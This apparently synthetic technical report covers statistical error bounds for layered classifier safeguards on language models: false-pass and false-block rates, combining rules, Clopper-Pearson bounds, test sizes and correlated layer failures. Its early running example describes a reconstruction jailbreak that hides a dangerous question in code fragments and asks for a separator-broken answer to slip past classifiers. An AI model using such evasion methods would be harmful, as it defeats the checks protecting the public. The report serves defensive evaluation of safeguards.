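# Statistical error bounds for layered classifier safeguards under adversarial probing

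## The two error rates and what a bound on them says

Companies that run large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. The companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that take in a request, an answer or both, and return a score for how likely the material is to be harmful. A threshold converts the score into a verdict of pass or block. A layered safeguard uses a fixed rule to combine the verdicts of two or more classifiers into one decision.

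Several large developers use classifier safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier on the input of Anthropic's Claude and another on the output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the cyber-misuse detectors that Google runs on Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as the company's layers, and warns customers that the checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

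A layered safeguard can let a harmful item through or block a harmless one. Testers can't work out from the design how often each error happens, so they estimate both rates from a finite number of labelled examples. The statistical problem is how far the true error rates could lie above the observed ones.

### One request, three layers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reconstruction attack" that worked against an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. The user pastes in a codebase and asks for an analysis. Small functions scattered through the code each return a fragment of a sentence, and the fragments, joined in the right order, form a question about how to make a dangerous substance. The user tells the model to join the fragments without writing the question out plainly, and to answer with a separator between all the characters.

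An input classifier scores the prompt. Most of the prompt is ordinary code, so the score might be 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, and the request passes.

The next layer is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe over all the model's layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The model has to combine the fragments internally before it can answer, so the probe may well flag what the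 input classifier passed.

The last safeguard is an output classifier, which scores the answer as the model writes it. In Sharma and colleagues' design, it produces a new score at every token, and generation stops as soon as one score crosses the threshold. It is unknown whether an answer broken up by separators would score high enough to be stopped.

The same three scores apply to a programmer with a legitimate reason to scatter string fragments through a codebase, and a false alarm makes that programmer lose work.

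For counting purposes, each item is reduced to one bit, blocked or not blocked. An item is a whole exchange, the request together with the answer, and a layer blocks it if the layer's score crosses the threshold at any point. The label also applies to the whole exchange. If the model refuses, the exchange contains nothing harmful, whatever the user wanted, so Cunningham and colleagues filtered refusals out of their jailbreak data before computing how many attacks got through.

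### Two rates on two populations

The false-pass rate is the share of harmful items, under a stated distribution, that the whole safeguard lets through. The false-block rate is the share of benign items, under a stated distribution, that the whole safeguard blocks. With $D_H$ for the distribution of harmful items and $D_B$ for the benign ones,

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D_H}[\text{safeguard passes }x],\qquad q=\Pr_{x\sim D_B}[\text{safeguard blocks }x].$$

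Much of the literature calls $p$ the false negative rate and $q$ the false positive rate.

The subscripts matter because each error rate depends on the inputs it is measured on. Kramár and colleagues evaluate each classifier on four benign and five harmful test sets, with separate false-pass rates for short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates on its benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average traffic. That benchmark tests the model without its outer safeguards, but the same caution applies to the error rates of safeguards. The system card also reports that the new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure is neither $p$ nor $q$, because the volume of blocked activity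 includes both correct and false blocks.

Live traffic is a mixture as well. If a share $\pi$ of it is harmful, the safeguard blocks a fraction

$$f=\pi(1-p)+(1-\pi)q$$

of everything. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* the company gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define the same figure as the share of all production queries refused. The slip is harmless in this direction. So long as the safeguard blocks harmful items more often than benign ones, $f$ is at least as large as $q$.

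Accuracy, the share of all items that the safeguard classifies correctly, does not show either error rate. Suppose a test set has 3,000 harmful and 30,000 benign items. Safeguard A passes 300 of the harmful items and blocks 30 of the benign ones, so its false-pass rate is 10% and its false-block rate is 0.1%. Safeguard B passes 30 harmful items and blocks 300 benign ones, so both its rates are 1%. Both safeguards make 330 mistakes in 33,000 items, an accuracy of 99%, but ten times as many attacks get past A. In traffic where one item in 10,000 is harmful, A's accuracy rises to 99.9% and B's stays at 99%, but both are below the 99.99% accuracy of having no safeguard at all.

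Summaries that ignore the threshold mislead in another way. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for instructions hidden in a model's input, points out that a detector can rank attacks above ordinary prompts on average and still score many attacks below the strict threshold needed to keep the false-block rate low.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Under the unanimous-pass rule an item passes only if every layer passes it, so any one layer can block. Sharma and colleagues' pair of classifiers works this way. Under the unanimous-block rule the safeguard blocks an item only if every layer flags it, as when a second classifier must confirm the first. With two layers there are four possible patterns of verdicts:

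| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Unanimous-pass decision | Unanimous-block decision | Who errs if the item is harmful | Who errs if it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | pass | both rules | neither |
| pass | block | block | pass | unanimous-block | unanimous-pass |
| block | pass | block | pass | unanimous-block | unanimous-pass |
| block | block | block | block | neither | both rules |

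The rules part ways only where the layers disagree. There the unanimous-pass rule gets every harmful item right and every benign item wrong, and the unanimous-block rule does the reverse. Write $p_1,p_2$ and $q_1,q_2$ for the rates of the single layers. The items that survive the unanimous-pass rule are a subset of those that survive either layer alone, which gives

$$p\le\min(p_1,p_2),\qquad q\ge\max(q_1,q_2),$$

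and for the unanimous-block rule $p\ge\max(p_1,p_2)$ and $q\le\min(q_1,q_2)$.

None of this requires the layers to err independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove the same point for the gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. Requiring a model's approval on top of a fixed check cannot raise false accepts and can only raise false rejects, however bad the model is. But how far the rates move depends on how the layers' errors are related. The product formulas in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, hold only if the layers fail independently.

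*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example of the unanimous-block rule from automated searches for security holes. A scorer flags 90% of real findings and 30% of spurious ones, and a second-stage judge flags 85% and 10%. If their errors are independent, both flag 76.5% of the real findings and 3% of the spurious ones. In this report's terms, adding the judge cuts the false-block rate from 30% to 3% but raises the false-pass rate from 10% to 23.5%. That trade-off may be good for triaging bug reports, but it is worse when each miss is a weapons recipe.

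Weighted scores fall between the two rules. Each layer gives a yes-or-no flag with a positive weight, and the safeguard blocks when the weights of the raised flags add up to at least a threshold. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) shows that, if each flag is the only one raised on some case, this matches the unanimous-pass rule on every case exactly when the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. If the threshold is so high that only the full set of flags can reach it, the score matches the unanimous-block rule. No choice of weights helps with the top row of the table. On 124 fresh test cases written blind by a model from another vendor, Zabolotnii's conjunction of gates and the tuned score each admitted 35 of the 79 planted faults.

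Many deployed systems are two-stage cascades, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and one that needs more examines only what the first flags. If the second stage then decides alone, the safeguard blocks exactly the items that both stages flag. This is the unanimous-block rule with a fraction of the computation. Because a first-stage flag only triggers a second check, designers can let that stage flag many harmless exchanges. In one version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage never examines a harmful exchange that the first stage passes, so they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. Their final design still blocks only what both stages flag, but the second stage combines the first-stage probe's score with its own classifier's score, using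 weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so both decisions depend on the probe.

Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds for the first stage. A probe score at or below $\tau_1$ passes the item, a score at or above $\tau_2$ blocks it, and a language model decides the cases in between. This follows neither unanimous rule, because the probe alone can pass or block an item.

The second stage of a cascade can also have less influence than a diagram suggests. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) sets up a cascade whose router blocks inputs above the score that 5% of benign inputs exceed, allows those below the score that 20% exceed, and refers the rest to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's benign verdict releases an input only if its router score is also no higher than the score that 10% of benign inputs exceed. The router therefore blocks 5% of benign inputs directly and allows 80% without review. Another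 5% go to review but are blocked whatever the arbitrator decides. The arbitrator affects only the remaining 10%, so the false-block rate is between 10% and 20% regardless of the arbitrator's accuracy.

### From a sample to a bound

An observed error rate describes only the test items. To apply it to a population, testers need independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling, which means drawing each test item independently from the distribution the claim is about. Testers can easily lose independence without noticing. To compare detectors, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) whose work had never entered the training data. This kept training data out of the test but didn't make the exchanges independent. Someone who spends an afternoon refining one trick produces dozens of near-copies, and a safeguard that misses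 one of them will probably miss most. The effective sample size of such a set may be little more than its number of distinct tricks.

The safeguard must also be frozen, meaning that its builders fixed the models, the thresholds and the combining rule before anyone looked at the test data. Then $p$ is a fixed unknown number, and each harmful test item is like one toss of a coin that comes up "pass" with probability $p$. If the builders pick a threshold because it did well on the test items, $p$ depends on the test results.

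Given both conditions, testers can compute an upper confidence bound: a number $U$ that falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated samples, here 5%. In symbols, with $S$ for the sample,

$$\Pr_S\,[\,p\le U(S)\,]\ge 0.95.$$

Learning theorists write the 0.95 as $1-\delta$. For example, a lemma in *Majority-of-Three* (2024) holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $S\sim P^n$", where $P^n$ means $n$ independent draws from one distribution $P$. This probability is over the draw of the test set, not the next request.

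A bound involves two percentages that people tend to confuse. In "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence", the 0.1% limits how often harmful items get through, and the remaining 5% is the risk that the limit is wrong because the test sample was lucky. The bound does not mean that the safeguard stops 95% of attacks or that an attack has a 5% chance of success. The same data support different pairs of limit and confidence level. If no harmful item passes in 3,000, the bound is about 0.10% at 95% confidence and about 0.15% at 99%.

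A 95% bound on the false-pass rate and a 95% bound on the false-block rate hold together with at least 90% confidence, because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. *Ensemble Validation* (2016) notes that if six bounds each fail with probability $\delta$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $6\delta$.

### The running example

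The safeguard in the running example has three layers: an input classifier, an activation probe and an output classifier. They are combined under the unanimous-pass rule. Testers run 3,000 harmful and 30,000 benign items through the whole safeguard, then count how many harmful items it passes and how many benign items it blocks. Each bound has 95% confidence unless the text gives another figure.

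The benign set is larger because tolerable false-block rates are very small. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, a tester expects 30 false blocks in 30,000 items but only three in 3,000, and with so few expected, the actual count could easily be one or six by chance.

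What the two counts can prove depends on the answers to three questions.

If the safeguard was fixed before testing, the number of layers hardly matters to the bound, since the whole stack acts as a single classifier with one verdict per item. If the builders used the test items to choose a threshold or a weight, the bound must also cover the alternatives they could have chosen. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each pair of classifiers by minimising attack success on the test set. This probably distorted the results only slightly, because equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

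*Was the test set reused?* A team that never tunes directly on its test items may still check each release against the same set and repair whatever failed last time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the effect this can have. After they had repaired their gates using a collection of deliberately broken work, the gates wrongly accepted none of 209 broken items, which gives a nominal upper bound of 1.8% on the false-accept rate. They then froze the gates and generated new kinds of breakage, and the false-accept rate was 23.3%. Some of that gap must come from the change in the kind of defect and not from reuse alone, but the 1.8% bound did not account for either effect.

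The formula for $p$ assumes that harmful items are random draws from $D_H$. An attacker who rewrites a blocked prompt and tries again is not drawing from any distribution that the testers fixed in advance. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes come close to full language-model classifiers on the test sets with a tiny fraction of the compute, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

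## Testing a finished safeguard

To bound an error rate of a frozen safeguard, testers need only the number of items they ran and the number of errors they counted. A miss is a harmful item that the safeguard passes. Since each independently drawn item is like one toss of the same biased coin, the number of misses in $n$ items follows the binomial distribution. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) bases its test-set bound on this fact, and the theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution.

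The bound doesn't depend on the safeguard's complexity. A keyword filter and a stack of three neural networks get the same bound if both miss 6 of 3,000 items. Learning theory does have measures of complexity, such as the growth function, which counts the different pass/block patterns that a family of classifiers can produce on a given number of items. These measures matter when the data are used to choose a classifier from the family, because one of many candidates may do well by luck. A frozen safeguard is a single candidate, chosen without the test data.

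Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier evaluates it on fresh examples. Builders who tune a threshold on the test items break that order. Testers do not need to multiply the individual layers' error rates, because the safeguard's final decisions already reflect any overlap between the layers' errors.

### No misses

Suppose the safeguard blocks all $n$ harmful items. If the true false-pass rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound $U$ is the largest rate at which a clean result still has probability at least $\delta$:

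$$(1-U)^n=\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad U=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

With $n=3{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $U$ is about 0.10%. The bound is wrong only if the true rate is above $U$ and the safeguard still blocks all 3,000 attempts, which by construction has a probability below 5%.

Because $1-p\le e^{-p}$, the bound is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is $\ln 20$, or about 2.996, so the bound after a test of $n$ items with no errors is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

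### When some items get through

The same reasoning works for any number of misses $k$. The bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^j(1-U)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It has no simple closed form for $k>0$, but it equals a quantile of the beta distribution, which any statistics package can compute:

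$$U=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\;k+1,\;n-k).$$

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to bound the missed-attack rate of a language model prompted to act as a block-or-allow classifier.

In the running example, 6 misses in 3,000 harmful items give an observed rate of 0.20% and a bound of about 0.39%. For benign items, 30 wrong blocks in 30,000 give an observed rate of 0.10% and a bound of about 0.14%. The second bound is much closer to its observed rate because 30 events give a more precise estimate than 6.

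Many evaluation reports use a normal approximation instead. They compute a standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ from the observed rate $\hat p$ and add a multiple of it to $\hat p$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for language-model benchmarks in general. With no misses, though, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too, which would mean the safeguard is perfect. With 6 misses, the upper bound is 0.33%, which is too low.

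Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations with 100 questions that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples. For safeguards, that many examples is not enough to justify it, because the expected number of errors matters more than the number of items. If the true false-pass rate is 0.05%, a test with 3,000 items has a 22% chance of showing no misses.

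Bowyer and colleagues also consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better near zero. But their main single-model simulation draws the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so it rarely includes rates as small as 0.1%. At such rates, the Wilson bound can be too low. After 0 misses in 3,000, its one-sided 95% bound is 0.090%, yet a safeguard whose true rate is just above that would produce no misses in such a test 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is practically the same as Clopper–Pearson here. For a safety claim, Clopper–Pearson seems better because its error rate never exceeds the stated one and its bound is only slightly higher than Wilson's.

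The code that Bowyer and colleagues print for SciPy, a Python library, returns a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Its upper end is therefore a 97.5% bound. For a test of 3,000 items with no failures, that bound is 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for a one-sided 95% bound. Both are valid, but testers should state which one they are reporting.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice here

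Hoeffding's inequality is the bound that most machine-learning courses teach first. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed average falls short of the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$p\le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At $n=3{,}000$ and 95% confidence the added term is 2.2 percentage points, whatever the observed rate.

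| Test result | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 3,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 6 misses in 3,000 | 0.20% | 0.39% | 2.4% |
| 30 wrong blocks in 30,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.81% |

All three Hoeffding figures are valid bounds, but they are much looser than the test results justify. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the standard deviation of an observed error rate as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest at $p=50\%$ and shrinks as errors become rare. With 3,000 items, it is 0.91 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and only 0.058 points at 0.1%. Hoeffding's added term doesn't depend on $p$, so it has to be wide enough for $p=50\%$ even when nearly every item has the same outcome.

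For error rates in the middle of the range, Hoeffding's square-root formula is only modestly looser than the exact calculation. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100, the formula gives an interval of 26% to 50% and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The difference in scaling matters near zero. After a test with no errors, the exact bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and Hoeffding's only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so ten times as much data makes the exact bound ten times smaller and Hoeffding's about three times smaller.

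Langford also gives a formula for use without a computer that keeps most of the advantage:

$$U\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat p\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 6 misses in 3,000 it gives 0.60%. That is looser than 0.39%, but four times better than Hoeffding.

### How many items a target needs

Turning the zero-miss formula around gives the size of test that a target $t$ requires, $n\ge\ln\delta/\ln(1-t)$. Each miss raises the requirement:

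| Target, at 95% confidence | No misses | 1 miss | 6 misses | No misses, using Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 1,180 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 11,840 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 118,400 | about 150 million |

The 3,000 harmful items in the running example are just enough to support a claim that the safeguard misses at most 0.1% of harmful items, and only if it misses none of the 3,000. Even then, they are too few to support a claim of 0.01%.

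The first column gives the smallest test that could suffice, and a team that plans for it will often fail with a good safeguard. If the true false-pass rate is 0.05%, half the target, the chance of no misses in 2,995 items is 22%, so the safeguard fails its test nearly four times in five. Even at a true rate of 0.01%, it fails about one time in four. A team should guess the true rate beforehand and choose a test large enough to tolerate the number of misses that rate implies.

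Builders can't train on the items they reserve for testing, so a larger test leaves them less training data. Langford calls this the one serious drawback of the test-set method, and gives it as a reason to study bounds that use the training data. Harmful exchanges that experts have written and labelled are expensive, and test designers often divide them into smaller groups. If the 3,000 items cover five kinds of attack with 600 each, finding no errors on one kind gives a bound of 0.50% for that kind. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each may fail with a probability of only 1%, which raises each bound to 0.76%.

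### Claiming both rates at once

The same division applies to a claim about both the false-pass rate and the false-block rate. Two separate 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. To guarantee 95%, testers split the 5% error allowance into $\delta_H$ for the harmful side and $\delta_B$ for the benign side, with $\delta_H+\delta_B=0.05$, and compute each bound with its own share.

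An even split of 2.5% each raises the false-pass bound from 0.10% to 0.12% with no misses, and from 0.39% to 0.43% with 6 misses. The false-block bound with 30 wrong blocks rises from 0.136% to 0.143%. If the split is instead 4% for the harmful side and 1% for the benign side, the false-pass bound with no misses is 0.107% and the false-block bound with 30 wrong blocks is 0.151%. An uneven split makes sense when the false-pass bound is close to a limit and the false-block bound is well below its own, but testers must fix the split before they see the counts so that they can't pick the one that makes the result look best.

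Jawad and colleagues divide their allowance this way between missed attacks and a claim about benign traffic. They assume that the harmful and benign items are independent samples, so the probabilities multiply and an even split could be 2.53% each instead of 2.5%, a negligible gain. Adding the two error probabilities stays valid even if the samples are related, for instance because someone wrote each benign item as a harmless version of a harmful one.

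### Items made from shared templates

Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and test sets for safeguards often violate it. A team that needs 3,000 harmful prompts may write 100 templates and fill each with 30 different substances, targets or languages. Prompts from the same template are near-copies and so not independent, much like a red-teamer's variations on one trick.

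The usual correction is the design effect from survey statistics. With $m$ variants per template and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two variants of the same template, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For $m=30$ and $\rho=0.5$ the factor is 15.5, so the 3,000 items provide as much information as about 194 independent ones. A test with no misses then gives a bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.10%. An ordinary error bar would grow only by the square root of the factor, a little under 4, but the zero-miss bound scales with $1/n$ and so grows by the full factor.

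*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured such correlations on existing benchmarks. For GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, $\rho$ was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems as 10 templates with 10 variants each, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, tasks from the same repository had a typical correlation of 0.034. In the running example, 3,000 items in groups of 30 would be equivalent to about 134 independent items at the first correlation and about 1,510 at the second. Both correlations come from tests of ability, and a safeguard's misses may cluster more or less.

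A clean test also can't be used to estimate the correlation between its own results. For grouped questions, Miller uses a clustered standard error, which adds up how far the results within each group deviate together from the average. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was about three times the naive error. But if every harmful item has the same outcome, no result deviates from the average, and the clustered error is zero, like the naive one. Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from a pilot or from earlier evaluations. For a safeguard, that could mean using results from an older version that missed more, assuming the new version's misses cluster in the same way.

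A cruder method needs no value for $\rho$. Testers count templates instead of prompts, and count a template as missed if the safeguard passes any of its 30 variants. If the templates are independent, 0 missed out of 100 gives a bound of 2.95% on the rate of missed templates. This also bounds the false-pass rate for single prompts, because the chance that a randomly chosen variant is missed can't exceed the chance that at least one of the 30 is. The 2.95% bound may be preferable when nobody has measured the correlation, because it avoids two assumptions behind the 1.5% figure: a guessed value of $\rho$ and the treatment of "194 items" as independent trials.

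Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same problem. Language models sample their answers at random, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for evaluation statistics, notes that one model's scores from two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. One run per prompt is fine, since $p$ averages over this randomness too. Running 3,000 prompts ten times each helps find prompts that only sometimes get through, but it doesn't produce 30,000 independent items, and Miller warns against pooling the answers as if it did.

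A team that reports a false-pass rate has to allow for its choice of templates, because the rate is a claim about harmful items that nobody has tested yet. It wouldn't have to if it claimed only to block these particular 3,000 prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions.

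### Wrong labels

The bounds treat every label as correct, but people and models both make labeling mistakes. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network for AI measurement, describes automated evaluations as those in which software, often a language model, grades the responses.

Some label errors only make the safeguard look worse than it is. If 1% of the 3,000 "harmful" items are actually benign, the safeguard will rightly pass most of those 30, and each one it passes counts as a miss. The benign set is even more sensitive to label errors. If 0.1% of the 30,000 "benign" items are actually harmful and the safeguard blocks them all, that produces 30 apparent wrong blocks, the entire count in the running example. Reading the 30 blocked items takes an afternoon, and testers should do it before anyone loosens a threshold. The blocked items should be mixed with items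 that passed, so that the readers don't know which label would help the safeguard.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they hide misses. Suppose an answer gets through and the grader takes it for a refusal or for harmless text. The exchange then drops out of the harmful set and nobody counts the miss. If the grader wrongly dismisses a share $g$ of the harmful exchanges that got through, the bound on the true rate becomes

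$$p\le\frac{U}{1-g}.$$

If the grader overlooks a share $g$ of the real misses, a clean test of 3,000 supports an upper bound of 0.125% at $g=20\%$ and 0.20% at $g=50\%$, instead of 0.10%. $g$ is hard to know. A grader's average accuracy is a poor guide, since an answer disguised well enough to fool the output classifier may well fool a grader built on a similar model. People therefore have to read a sample of the passed exchanges that the grader labeled harmless, because re-checking only the recorded misses can lower the count but can't raise it.

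A published test set shows how these errors compare in size. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several safety classifiers on 5,711 harmless items and 3,063 harmful ones drawn from eight public datasets. They mapped the original labels onto two classes, used a language model to discard inconsistent cases and had people check samples. Llama Guard 3 recognised 96.1% of the harmful items. It missed about 120, or 3.9%, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 4.5% on the miss rate. Sampling error adds about 0.6 percentage points to the observed rate. If 1% of the harmful labels were wrong, those errors could account for up to one percentage point of the observed rate. The bound applies only to this mixture of datasets, in which one set of jailbreaks supplies 800 of the items.

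### Stopping when the count looks good

All the formulas assume that testers chose $n$ without regard to the results. A team with a target miss rate of 0.1% might instead test 2,995 harmful items and stop if there are no misses. If there is one miss, the team continues to a total of about 4,740 items and stops if there are no more. If there are two by then, it continues to about 6,290. At each of these points, the ordinary 95% bound would just meet the target.

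If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the safeguard should pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It has a 5% chance of passing at the first look, and the second and third looks add 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.4%. Further extensions raise the total. This happens because the team reports only the bound that came out well, even though each bound is correct on its own.

A team that wants the option to extend a test can plan for it by dividing the 5% error allowance among several looks at the data. With three planned looks, each gets a third of the allowance, and a first look with no failures then needs about 4,100 items instead of 2,995 to support the same bound. Teams that want to check after every item can use anytime-valid methods, which Jawad and colleagues describe as testing hypotheses fixed beforehand on data that arrive in sequence. These methods give wider bounds than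 Clopper–Pearson at any single sample size because the bounds have to hold at all sample sizes.

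## How the errors of the layers combine

If the whole safeguard has been tested, there is no need to know how the layers' errors overlap, but often nobody has run that test. A company may buy its input classifier from a vendor, train the probe itself and reuse an output classifier from an older product. It then has only a separate pair of error rates for each layer.

Suppose the input classifier in the running example misses 5% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 0.3% of benign ones. The probe misses 4% and wrongly blocks 0.2%, and the output classifier misses 2% and wrongly blocks 0.1%. In practice each of these six rates needs its own confidence bound, but the problem of combining them is easier to see if we treat them as exact.

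### What the separate rates determine

Under the unanimous-pass rule the whole safeguard misses no more harmful items than its best layer does, so at most 2% here. For a lower limit, note that the share of items caught by at least one layer can't exceed the sum of the shares that each layer catches. With $k$ layers and miss rates $p_1,\dots,p_k$, this gives

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_j p_j-(k-1)\Bigr)\;\le\;p\;\le\;\min_j p_j.$$

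Here the sum is 11%, far below the 200% that would make the lower limit positive, so $p$ lies anywhere from 0 to 2%.

The false-block rate is at least that of the worst layer. It can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates, which it reaches when no two layers flag the same benign item:

$$\max_j q_j\;\le\;q\;\le\;\min\Bigl(1,\;\sum_j q_j\Bigr).$$

That puts $q$ between 0.3% and 0.6%. These are the Fréchet bounds, which *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves for a gate that stops an AI agent's action when any judge flags it. The separate rates can't narrow either range. For example, $p$ is 2% if the other two layers also miss everything the output classifier misses, and zero if no item escapes all three.

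People who want a single number usually assume that the layers err independently and multiply their error rates. The chance that all three miss a harmful item is then $0.05\times0.04\times0.02$, or 0.004%. This predicts 0.12 misses in 3,000 harmful items, while the Fréchet bounds allow up to 60, so assuming independence can understate the false-pass rate by a factor of 500. For benign items, independence gives a false-block rate of $1-0.997\times0.998\times0.999$, or 0.599%, so the assumption is nearly harmless there because the worst case is 0.6%. Under the unanimous-block rule, the false-pass rate $p$ lies between 5% and 11%, and multiplying can instead understate the false-block rate $q$, which can be as high as 0.1%.

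Neither calculation works if the rates come from different populations, such as a vendor's test set and the company's own red-team data.

It takes very little correlation to make the product wrong. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed architecture for layered safeguards, gives the exact relation for two layers whose misses have correlation $\rho$:

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

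For the input classifier and the probe, the product $p_1p_2$ is 0.2% and the square-root term is about 4.3%. A weak correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to 0.63%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 1.5%.

### Why layers miss the same items

Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated (Dung and Mai, 2026, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared, but they analyze training methods conceptually and do not measure any classifiers.

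Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, policy taxonomies and infrastructure as reasons safeguard layers fail together. If builders train all three layers on examples labelled under one list of forbidden topics, a dangerous topic missing from the list may get past all of them. If they fine-tune the input and output classifiers from the same base model, a cipher that the base model can't read may defeat both. Separating the components doesn't solve this. Bhardwaj and colleagues call their agent gates structurally independent because the worker can't write to them, but caution that this doesn't show the gates' errors are uncorrelated.

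Layers with nothing in common would still tend to miss the same items, because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, modelled this for programs that several teams write separately to the same specification. In the terms used here, let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer, drawn at random from all the layers that builders might have produced, misses item $x$. Then $k$ layers drawn independently all miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^k$, and the joint miss rate is the average over harmful items:

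$$\Pr[\text{all }k\text{ miss}]=\mathbb E\bigl[\theta(X)^k\bigr]\;\ge\;\bigl(\mathbb E[\theta(X)]\bigr)^k.$$

With two or more layers, the two sides are equal only if every item is equally hard. For two layers, the gap equals the variance of $\theta$. Although the layers' errors are independent on any one item, they are correlated across items, because a miss by one layer is evidence that the item is hard.

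Suppose each layer has a 0.9 probability of missing any given item among 2% of the harmful items, and a 0.01 probability of missing any given item among the other 98%. A single layer then misses 2.78% of harmful items on average.

| Layers | All miss, according to the model | Product of the average rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| 2 | 1.63% | 0.077% |
| 3 | 1.46% | 0.0021% |
| 5 | 1.18% | 0.0000017% |

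With three layers, the true miss rate is nearly 700 times the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Almost all the remaining misses are hard items, and each additional layer catches only a tenth of them. A test of any one layer would show an unremarkable miss rate of just under 3%.

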